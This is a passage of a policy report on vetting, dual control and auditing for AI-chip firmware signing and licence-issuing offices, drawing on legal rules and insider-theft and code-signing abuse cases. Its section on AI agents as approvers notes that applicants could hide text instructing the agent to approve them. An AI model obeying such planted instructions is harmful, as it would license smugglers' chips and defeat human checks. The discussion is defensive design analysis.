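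The base-rate problem is less serious when an organisation is choosing people than when it is accusing them. Suppose 1% of applicants for a signing post are corrupt and the office rejects everyone who fails a test at the council's first setting. About one in six honest applicants would lose the job, which is unfair but tolerable if they can take another one with no mark against their name. Only about 0.24% of those who pass would be corrupt. If any two of ten signers can use the key, this screening reduces the chance that at least two are corrupt from 0.43% to 0.026%.

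This is the best case for a mediocre test, and it has two weaknesses. A foreign intelligence service would train its recruits to pass. The test can also only detect people who are already corrupt, and a criminal with millions to spend can approach signers after they are hired. Retesting everyone each year would bring back the problem of false positives, because about one honest signer in six would fail each round and the office would have to decide what to do with them.

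The same arithmetic applies to monitoring software, which a company is more likely to use. If a program checks 1,000 employees every day and wrongly flags each one 0.1% of the time, it will produce about one false alarm a day, which is manageable if somebody investigates each alarm. At 1% it would produce about ten a day, and the reviewers might soon start dismissing them, as Cloudflare's staff did with their certificate alerts. Monitoring only the 20 people who can sign would reduce false alarms to about one every five days, even at the 1% rate.

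### What American law lets a chipmaker do

No US law appears to require a chipmaker to vet the people who sign its firmware. Companies that do classified work must get security clearances for the relevant staff, but ordinary commercial firmware is not classified. The main duty in the Chip Security Act concerns a mechanism for verifying where chips are, and does not address the trustworthiness of the people who control that mechanism. A chipmaker can vet its signers voluntarily, within the limits of employment law.

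The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from asking applicants or employees to take a polygraph. Some security firms and drug companies are exempt, and the federal government may test the staff of certain defence and intelligence contractors. Any private employer can also request a test while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft or industrial espionage, if the employee had access to what was taken and the employer reasonably suspects the employee was involved. Even then, it cannot dismiss someone based on the result alone. A chipmaker might therefore be able to request a polygraph after a key disappeared, but not when deciding whether to give someone the smart card.

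Credit checks are easier. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that wants a report from an outside agency must tell the applicant in writing and get permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, it must supply a copy so that the applicant can point out errors. Some states go further. California, where Nvidia is based, bans credit checks for most jobs, but its exceptions include managers and people with access to trade secrets. A firmware signer there would probably fall under one of them.

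Medical and psychological screening would be harder to copy from the nuclear programmes. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally forbids medical examinations, including psychological tests that look for mental disorders, before a job offer. It allows them for current employees only when they are related to the job and necessary for the business. An employer would struggle to justify the HRP's yearly medical assessment for someone whose sensitive duty is to read a request and insert a smart card.

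Congress has also given plant operators the right to check applicants' fingerprints against FBI records. A chipmaker generally has to use a commercial background-check company, which searches court records under names that the applicant supplied or the company found. Such a check can miss an impostor, as it did at KnowBe4.

Employers generally cannot restrict signing roles to US citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers, with some exceptions, from rejecting permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to some foreign nationals inside the United States counts as an export and can need a licence. But those rules treat permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum much like citizens, so they seldom justify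 a citizens-only policy.

The Justice Department found that Honda Aircraft, which makes business jets, had misunderstood the export rules and published at least 25 job advertisements that unlawfully required particular kinds of citizenship status. In 2019 the company agreed to pay a penalty of $44,626. That penalty would be trivial for Nvidia, but a chipmaker that made the same mistake would also exclude good candidates and gain very little security, since American citizens can become spies too, as Walker and Ames did.

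A government may also threaten a signer's relatives abroad. An employer that excluded everyone with family in China could face a national-origin discrimination claim. It would be safer to ask all signers the same questions about foreign contacts and pressure, and to rely on controls that make a threat less useful, such as keeping the second signer's name secret.

Congress could remove some of these obstacles by passing a law that names the signing jobs and specifies their checks, as it has helped the NRC do for power plants. If the signers worked for a government regulator, as in Petrie's design, the government could also require security clearances, which are generally open only to citizens. That arrangement would leave the chipmaker's firmware signers under ordinary employment law, even though their key is more powerful.

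*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), voluntary guidance from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for companies that develop AI. The levels concern the protection of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The third level should probably stop organised criminals and insiders, while the fourth and fifth are meant for increasingly determined operations by the most capable states. The report recommends giving fewer people access to the weights and setting up an insider threat programme. This is sensible advice for signing keys too, but the levels were not written for chipmakers and don't assess who can get firmware signed.

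### Thefts at Google and TSMC

The chip industry's recent insider cases involved stolen secrets rather than misused signatures. On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026) reports that Ding joined Google in 2019 and uploaded files to his personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. Prosecutors presented evidence that he took more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputers, including details of its own AI chips and of systems built with GPUs. While still at Google, he secretly became involved with technology companies in China and founded one.

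Ding used his normal access and took about four files a working day, which would have been easy to miss. Vetting him when he was hired could not have uncovered a theft that began about three years later. A duty to disclose outside business interests would have forced him to reveal the Chinese companies or lie about them, which would have given Google grounds to dismiss him before it could prove any theft. Google eventually detected unusual activity and reported it to the authorities.

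Prosecutors also alleged that another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, so that he seemed to be at work. The colleague may have thought it was a harmless favour. The same trick could fool a signing office that relied on badge records to prove that two people were in the room, so the office would also need a camera or a guard.

Three months after Ding's conviction, a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison for stealing trade secrets from TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. Chen had left TSMC for the local subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, which supplies TSMC with chipmaking equipment. Channels Television's *Taiwan Jails Ex-TSMC Engineer In Trade Secrets Case* reports that he used his ties with former colleagues to help his new employer win more of TSMC's business. Three people then working for TSMC received sentences of two to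 six years. The court ordered the subsidiary to pay TSMC NT$100 million ($3.2 million) and fined it NT$50 million. Tokyo Electron said investigators had found no evidence that the organisation itself was involved.

The court found that Chen wanted to do well in his new job, a motive that a check for debts or foreign contacts would be unlikely to reveal. The case also shows that people who leave can still be a risk, because Chen had lost his own access to TSMC's systems but remained friends with former colleagues who still had theirs. A signing office should tell its staff to report any request from a former colleague, however friendly. When a signer leaves, it should also review the people who worked closely with them.

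Vetting and monitoring matter more for protecting secrets than for preventing improper signatures. An engineer has to read confidential designs to do the job, and it is hard to tell whether they are reading to work or to steal. But an improper signature should show up in a daily reconciliation, so vetting the operators is a second line of defence. Vetting firmware developers is more useful, because a backdoor can look like an honest mistake and the best evidence of intent may lie in the developer's finances or contacts.

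### Who vets the chief executive?

Vetting programmes usually examine employees on behalf of an organisation's leaders. Events at Nvidia in November 2026 raised the question of who vets the leaders. On 8 November, Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Jensen Huang. The board said it had no reason to believe national security or the company's secrets had been compromised. Two days later, according to Nvidia, the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm to conduct the investigation.

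Huang resigned in the middle of the month after acknowledging a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips. US officials believe the former executive was a spy for China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports, however, that the attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion. The department is separately investigating possible export violations at Megaspeed. Huang told Congress that he did not believe she was a spy or that he had ever given her sensitive information.

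On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. In a statement that Mint reproduced, the board said its directors had received input from senior levels of the US government and were confident that his return "poses no national security risk". President Trump also said the government had no reason to believe it posed one. According to WFTV, the board had said only days earlier that it did not intend to bring Huang back, and Trump took credit for the change. The independent investigation continues.

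Neither Nvidia's statements nor these news reports mention signing keys, and there is no public evidence that anyone tried to use Huang to get firmware signed. The case is relevant to signing authority only because a chief executive can influence who holds the keys and what those people approve.

At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang conceded that he had not reported the relationship to the board or the government, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He had also told lawmakers that the government never gave him a "defensive briefing", a warning to someone a foreign intelligence service may be targeting. If so, neither side told the other what it knew. A chipmaker can't vet its staff against intelligence it has never seen, so it would need an agreed government contact who could pass on warnings and a board member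 cleared to receive them.

It was also unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for compliance. Lawmakers said Huang had portrayed the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, as in charge of export compliance, but Teter told them he was not. Nvidia has since formed a committee of independent directors to oversee trade compliance and national security risks, and is looking for a chief compliance officer. The company said in its 23 November statement that the officer would report to a committee of the board. Engadget later reported that the officer would answer to Huang as well as the board, which would make it awkward for the officer to investigate him.

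In the HRP, a supervisor can remove a subordinate at once, but a chief executive answers only to the board, which meets just a few times a year. Removing a founder can also be very expensive. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 31% on the day of Huang's reinstatement, which shows how much pressure a board could face to resolve its doubts in his favour. The HRP's rule is to resolve doubts against the employee, which is easier when the employee is a technician whom the employer can replace.

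The US government partly addresses this at companies that do classified work by requiring both the most senior executive and the staff who handle the secrets to hold clearances. Congress could apply a similar rule to any company whose signatures control AI chips, with the government doing the checks. But a government that wanted a particular executive to stay, for economic or political reasons, would also have a conflict of interest.

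If the chief executive had no signing powers, security would depend less on anyone's judgement of his character. The board could bar him from holding a smart card, choosing or dismissing signers, or lifting a suspension, and give those powers to an officer only the independent directors could remove. He would still decide what products the company makes, so he could order engineers to weaken a licence check and get the change through every normal approval. To prevent that, the chips would have to reject firmware without a second signature from an organisation he does not run.

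## Where people can approve licences for millions of chips

Two people can take days to review a firmware release, because a chipmaker signs few of them. They would have much less time for each licence. Suppose an office is responsible for one million chips, and each needs a new licence after 30 days of use. The office must sign about 33,300 licences a day. If one person spends two minutes on each, the work takes 1,111 hours a day, which requires 139 people reviewing for eight hours without a break. Having a second person review each licence doubles that to 278. Chips also run at weekends, so if reviewers work five days a week, the office would need about 390 of them.

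Shorter licences require more signatures. Petrie's allowance of just under eight days would mean about 130,000 a day. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits into each chip, with a separate licence for each circuit. To estimate how often a random number might repeat, he assumes a million chips with 1,000 circuits each and two licences per circuit per day, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second.

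Spending two minutes on each chip would also be a waste of time, because a chip's identity and its owner's name give a reviewer almost nothing to judge. The office could instead approve customers in batches of 10,000 chips, which would leave 100 decisions a month. With ten full-time staff, two reviewers could each spend a full working day on every decision.

Approving licences in batches makes each decision far more valuable to a briber. If the earlier example's premium of $62,500 a chip is spread over four years, a 30-day licence is worth about $1,300 to a smuggler for one chip and about $13 million for a batch of 10,000.

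### What Let's Encrypt leaves to people

Signing itself can run without people at this scale. Let's Encrypt, the certificate authority that automated its checks on applicants, often issued ten million certificates a day by late 2025, according to *10 years* (2025) by the Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit that runs it. That is 300 times the load of the imagined licensing office.

Under the rules that ISRG (2026) published in May, software confirms that the applicant controls the domain, for example by looking for an agreed change to the website. It repeats the check from several places on the internet, so that diverting traffic near one of them is less likely to fool it. The software then checks the draft certificate for errors, an HSM signs it, and the applicant usually has it within seconds.

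At Let's Encrypt, people handle the steps that could affect every certificate. The root keys stay offline, and using one requires a person to act directly. It takes at least two people to create a key or enter a room that contains the signing systems. A second person must review any change to those systems, and no one is allowed both to change the core code alone and to install software on them.

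This works because software can test directly whether someone controls a domain. ISRG doesn't try to find out who the applicant is, and advises people to treat certificate holders as anonymous. A licensing office could use software to check whether a chip is on a customer's list, but it couldn't check as reliably by software whether the customer is a front for a smuggler.

An automated system also repeats any error in its code. In 2020 Let's Encrypt disclosed that a bug had made its software skip some required checks, affecting about three million certificates then in use.

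### How Microsoft came to sign malware

Microsoft's driver-signing programme has the harder task of judging whether another company's software is safe. Before signing a driver, Microsoft vets the company's identity, scans the driver for malware and requires laboratory compatibility tests.

In 2021 someone got malicious drivers through Microsoft's signing process. Microsoft's *Investigating and Mitigating Malicious Drivers* (2021) reported no evidence that the signing certificate had been exposed or that anyone had broken into the signing infrastructure. The drivers let video game players in China fake their location, which a chip smuggler might also want to do.

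After three security companies alerted Microsoft in October 2022, it found that several developer accounts had been submitting malicious drivers to get its signature, according to eSecurity Planet's *Malware in Signed Microsoft Drivers*. One of the three companies, Sophos, later found 133 malicious drivers, 100 of them signed by Microsoft, according to Brandt (2023), *Microsoft Revokes Malicious Drivers in Patch Tuesday Culling*. Each submitter had needed a registered account and an extended validation certificate. The attackers apparently wrote one driver and made dozens of variants to submit by disguising it with packing software, which hides a program's contents. Most legitimate drivers aren't packed, so Microsoft could have sent packed ones to a human analyst.

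A newer Microsoft service, Artifact Signing, gives developers certificates that last only 72 hours. From May 2025, a criminal group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest obtained more than a thousand of these certificates and charged ransomware gangs thousands of dollars to sign their malware. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) says the group very likely passed the identity checks with stolen American and Canadian identities. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), the group set up hundreds of fraudulent accounts and operated for about a year before Microsoft seized its website.

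The short lifetime of the certificates did little to stop Fox Tempest, because the group could keep getting new ones. Automatic renewal would likewise let a front company keep getting new licences, so the office should spend most of its staff time on new customers. Reviewers with a whole day for each decision could look for evidence from sources outside the applicant's control, though they might still believe a well-prepared lie, as Nvidia's honest inspectors allegedly did in Taiwan.

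### The path of a licence

A licensing office could combine automatic signing with human approval of customers as follows:

1. **Request.** The chip generates a random number and signs it together with its identity, firmware version and remaining allowance. The owner's software sends the result to the office.
2. **Entitlement record.** The office looks up the chip in a register that lists each customer's chips, their permitted sites and the date when the approval ends. Two people have already signed this record with their smart cards.
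3. **Automated check.** Software confirms that the chip's signature is genuine, its location is plausible, nobody has reported it stolen and it has less than ten days of use left. A request that fails goes to a person.
4. **Issuing key.** The office signs licences with a key that it replaces every month. Two people authorize each new issuing key at a ceremony, using a main key that otherwise stays offline.
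5. **Signature.** The HSM verifies both approvers' signatures on the entitlement record, then signs a licence containing the chip's identity, the random number and the allowance.
6. **Log.** An independent log operator records the licence and returns a signed receipt. The chip accepts the licence only with the receipt.

The HSM has to verify the approvers' signatures itself. Otherwise, someone who controlled the office's servers could invent a customer and tell the HSM that two people had approved it.

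The ten-day rule stops customers from stockpiling licences. Petrie suggested a similar safeguard, in which the regulator asks for signed evidence that a chip has used its earlier licences. He also proposed that the regulator immediately sign requests from chips it has already authorized, at least where a chip can't securely record which licences it has used.

A chip without a trustworthy clock can't detect that an issuing key has expired. The log operator can, so it should refuse a receipt for any licence signed with an expired key. A thief who stole last month's issuing key would then also need the log operator's key. Petrie recommends different signing keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were split into ten equal batches, one stolen key would affect only 100,000 of them.

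### Decisions that need two people

| Decision | What a corrupt employee could do | Additional safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a new customer | License a front company's chips every month | Evidence from people who don't profit from the sale |
| Raise a customer's limit | Hide smuggled chips among a real customer's | A delivery record for every added chip |
| Change the automated rules | Let any request through | Independent tests before the change takes effect |
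| Make an exception | License a chip that failed its location check | An exception that covers one licence only |
| Use an emergency override | Sign while the checks are off | A fixed end time and a review of every licence issued |

The number of exceptions depends on how often the automated checks reject honest requests. If they reject 1% of 33,300 requests a day, and two people spend ten minutes on each rejection, exceptions alone will occupy about 14 reviewers. At 0.1%, they will occupy one or two. An office with too many exceptions would be tempted to waive a check for its largest customers, as Richard Sherman's employer did with phones.

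Rule changes deserve the most care, because altering one line could approve licences for all of the million chips. The office could treat these changes like firmware, with two people reading the code and an independent laboratory rebuilding it.

One person should be able to pause new approvals, since a false alarm would only delay some customers, but resuming them should take two people. No single person should be able to stop renewals for existing customers, because an insider could use that power for sabotage or extortion.

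### Caps and delays

The simplest cap limits how many licences the HSM signs in a day, but it can't be very tight because it has to allow for busy days. An office that normally signs 33,300 licences a day and sets the cap at 40,000 leaves room for 6,700 false licences on an ordinary day. A cap on each customer is more useful. If a customer's entitlement record covers 8,000 chips, the HSM should refuse to license an 8,001st under that customer's name.

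Fox Tempest's methods show how to get around such a limit. The group spread more than a thousand certificates across hundreds of accounts, so the average account may have had only a few. But Microsoft found that all the signing activity used an email address tied to a very small number of internet addresses. A licensing office should look for such links and apply one cap to all customers that share an owner, a payer or a site.

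Large grants should also take effect only after a delay. The office could hold any approval of more than 1,000 chips for a week and notify the chipmaker and a separate team of reviewers, who could object. Flying Tiger's order, at about 1,040 chips, would have been just over the threshold. To stop a smuggler from applying for 999 chips at a time, the office would add up each customer's grants over several months.

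Waiting for a licence is expensive if the chips have already arrived. A chip that costs $62,500 and lasts four years loses about $43 in value a day, so 10,000 idle chips would cost their owner $3 million in a week. Honest customers could avoid most of this loss by applying when they place the order. For a new customer, the office could license a tenth of the chips, inspect the site and then license the rest. This would also make the first corrupt approval less valuable.

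### How many licences to audit

An auditor can estimate how likely a random sample is to expose false licences. If f of N licences are false and the auditor checks s of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

P = 1 − (1 − f/N)ˢ.

If 300 in a million licences are false, each check has a 0.03% chance of finding one. An auditor who makes 10,000 checks has a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 5%.

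| False licences in a million | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks | 100,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,040 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is good at finding large frauds but often misses small ones. That suits a licensing office fairly well, since a smuggler with three chips does much less harm than one with a thousand.

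The formula assumes that the auditor recognizes every false licence in the sample. If each check has a 50% chance of exposing one, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%. An auditor who reads only the application may have almost no chance of spotting a false licence, because a front company's paperwork is designed to look right. A useful check would require proof of identity and location from the chip itself, and some checks should include a visit. Symantec's quarterly reviews also show that the sample must include tests and exceptions.

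The auditor should sample licences at random, rather than customers, because the 300 false licences might all belong to one company among 500. Visiting 50 companies at random would give only a 10% chance of reaching it, whereas 10,000 randomly chosen licences would probably include some of that company's.

A computer could check all million licences, not just a sample, against the chipmaker's delivery records. Unlike the daily reconciliation of signatures with approved requests, this check would use records from another organisation. It would expose even a single licence for a chip that the chipmaker had never shipped or had sold to someone else, or that two customers both claimed.

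The workload depends on how accurate the records are. If clerical errors cause mismatches in 0.1% of honest licences, the office would have to investigate about 1,000 honest licences as well as the 300 false ones. At 20 minutes each, these 1,300 cases would take one person about 54 working days. If the error rate were 1%, there would be about 10,300 cases, and investigators might start to assume that every mismatch was a clerical error.

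Full reconciliation would not have caught the Taiwanese order, because Supermicro delivered those servers to the customer named on the paperwork. The office should therefore match every licence by computer and reserve its inspectors for a random sample of chips whose records look perfect.

### Approval fatigue

The evidence suggests that a human reviewer would miss many of the software's errors, though some people would still prefer to have one look at every licence as a last defence. In an experiment published in 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. If 300 licences in a million were false, a reviewer who handled 240 a day would receive a false one about every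 14 working days.

Software that has already marked a request as safe could make reviewers less careful, a tendency called automation bias. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people doing a simulated flight task with a computer that was usually right missed problems it didn't report, and sometimes followed its bad advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. In a further experiment, published in 2000, crews of two made these errors as often as people working alone.

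Although a simulated flight is very different from a licence application, the finding for crews is a serious warning for dual control, because two reviewers who see the same green tick may both rely on it. The office could hide the software's result until both reviewers had recorded their own decisions. It could also require each reviewer to enter something that isn't in the application, such as the name of the person at the landlord's office who confirmed the lease.

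Approving customers in batches helps most. With 100 decisions a month and ten staff, each person would review about one application a day instead of 240. A manager could add a few false applications each month to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they miss.

### Could an AI agent be the second approver?

An AI agent could read every page of every application without getting tired, and a gang couldn't bribe it or coerce it by taking relatives hostage. It might well notice that a data centre doesn't have enough electricity for 130 servers, as Flying Tiger's didn't. An understaffed office would be tempted to count the agent as one of the two approvers.

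But if the human approver can change the agent's instructions, replace the model or edit the documents it sees, one person controls both approvals. The applicant also writes much of what the agent reads, and could hide text in it telling the agent to approve the application. As with AI code review, an insider could also test drafts privately on the same model.

Using one model to review every application would also let a smuggler who finds a successful form of application use it repeatedly. A human reviewer who defers to the model would do little to stop this.

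Defenders of AI approval can answer that people have similar faults. The officials in Schikora's study talked each other into corruption, and honest code reviewers often miss the same flaws. An office could reduce the danger by having an outside organisation run the agent, so that none of the office's own employees could alter it. That would make the agent's decision more independent, but the outside organisation's staff would become signing insiders too, and the agent could still accept forged evidence.

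It is safer to keep the two human approvals and add a veto for the agent. An insider who took control of the agent could then delay honest customers but could not license a fake one. If the agent wrongly blocked 5% of honest applications, two further reviewers would have to check about five a month. A small office could manage that.

### Outages and delay

Short licences limit how long a smuggler can use chips after the office stops renewing their licences, but honest customers' chips would also stop working sooner if the office couldn't sign. The comparison below assumes that a million chips renew at evenly spread times, and only when their licences run out.

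| Licence length | Signatures a day | Chips that stop during a one-day outage | Longest use after the last licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000,000 | 100% | 1 day |
| 8 days | 125,000 | 12.5% | 8 days |
| 30 days | 33,300 | 3.3% | 30 days |
| 90 days | 11,100 | 1.1% | 90 days |

Letting chips renew ten days early, as in the process above, would protect customers much better, because an outage of less than ten days would not stop any chip that had renewed promptly and stayed powered. But a smuggler could then keep a chip running for up to 40 days after the last licence instead of 30.

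Early renewal looks worthwhile for 30-day licences. At $43 per chip per day, ten more days' use of the Taiwanese order's 1,040 chips would be worth about $450,000. Without early renewal, a single one-day outage would stop 33,300 chips for an average of half a day and cost their owners about $700,000. The result would be different if the office feared a few weeks of dangerous AI training more than the financial value of the chips.

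Power cuts are harder to handle. In both of Petrie's designs a chip loses its remaining allowance when it switches off, so a blackout at a large data centre could produce 100,000 requests at once. The surge would look like an attack and exceed a daily cap of 40,000. The office could let such requests exceed the cap if every chip was already on an entitlement record and the customer's site had really lost power. If the office were offline at the same time, none of those chips could restart.

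An office can reduce that risk by keeping at least two sites that can each run the whole system, as ISRG does. Petrie suggests satellite links, or even carrying licences to a data centre on storage devices. He also warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would stop permanently. The office therefore needs backups in several places, each with its own two-person control.

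The office should set its emergency procedure before an outage, when nobody is pressing it to lower its standards. For example, two people could authorize seven-day licences for chips already on an entitlement record, but not for new customers. Once the system was working, the office would compare every emergency licence with the delivery records and put the affected chips back on the normal checks at their next renewal.
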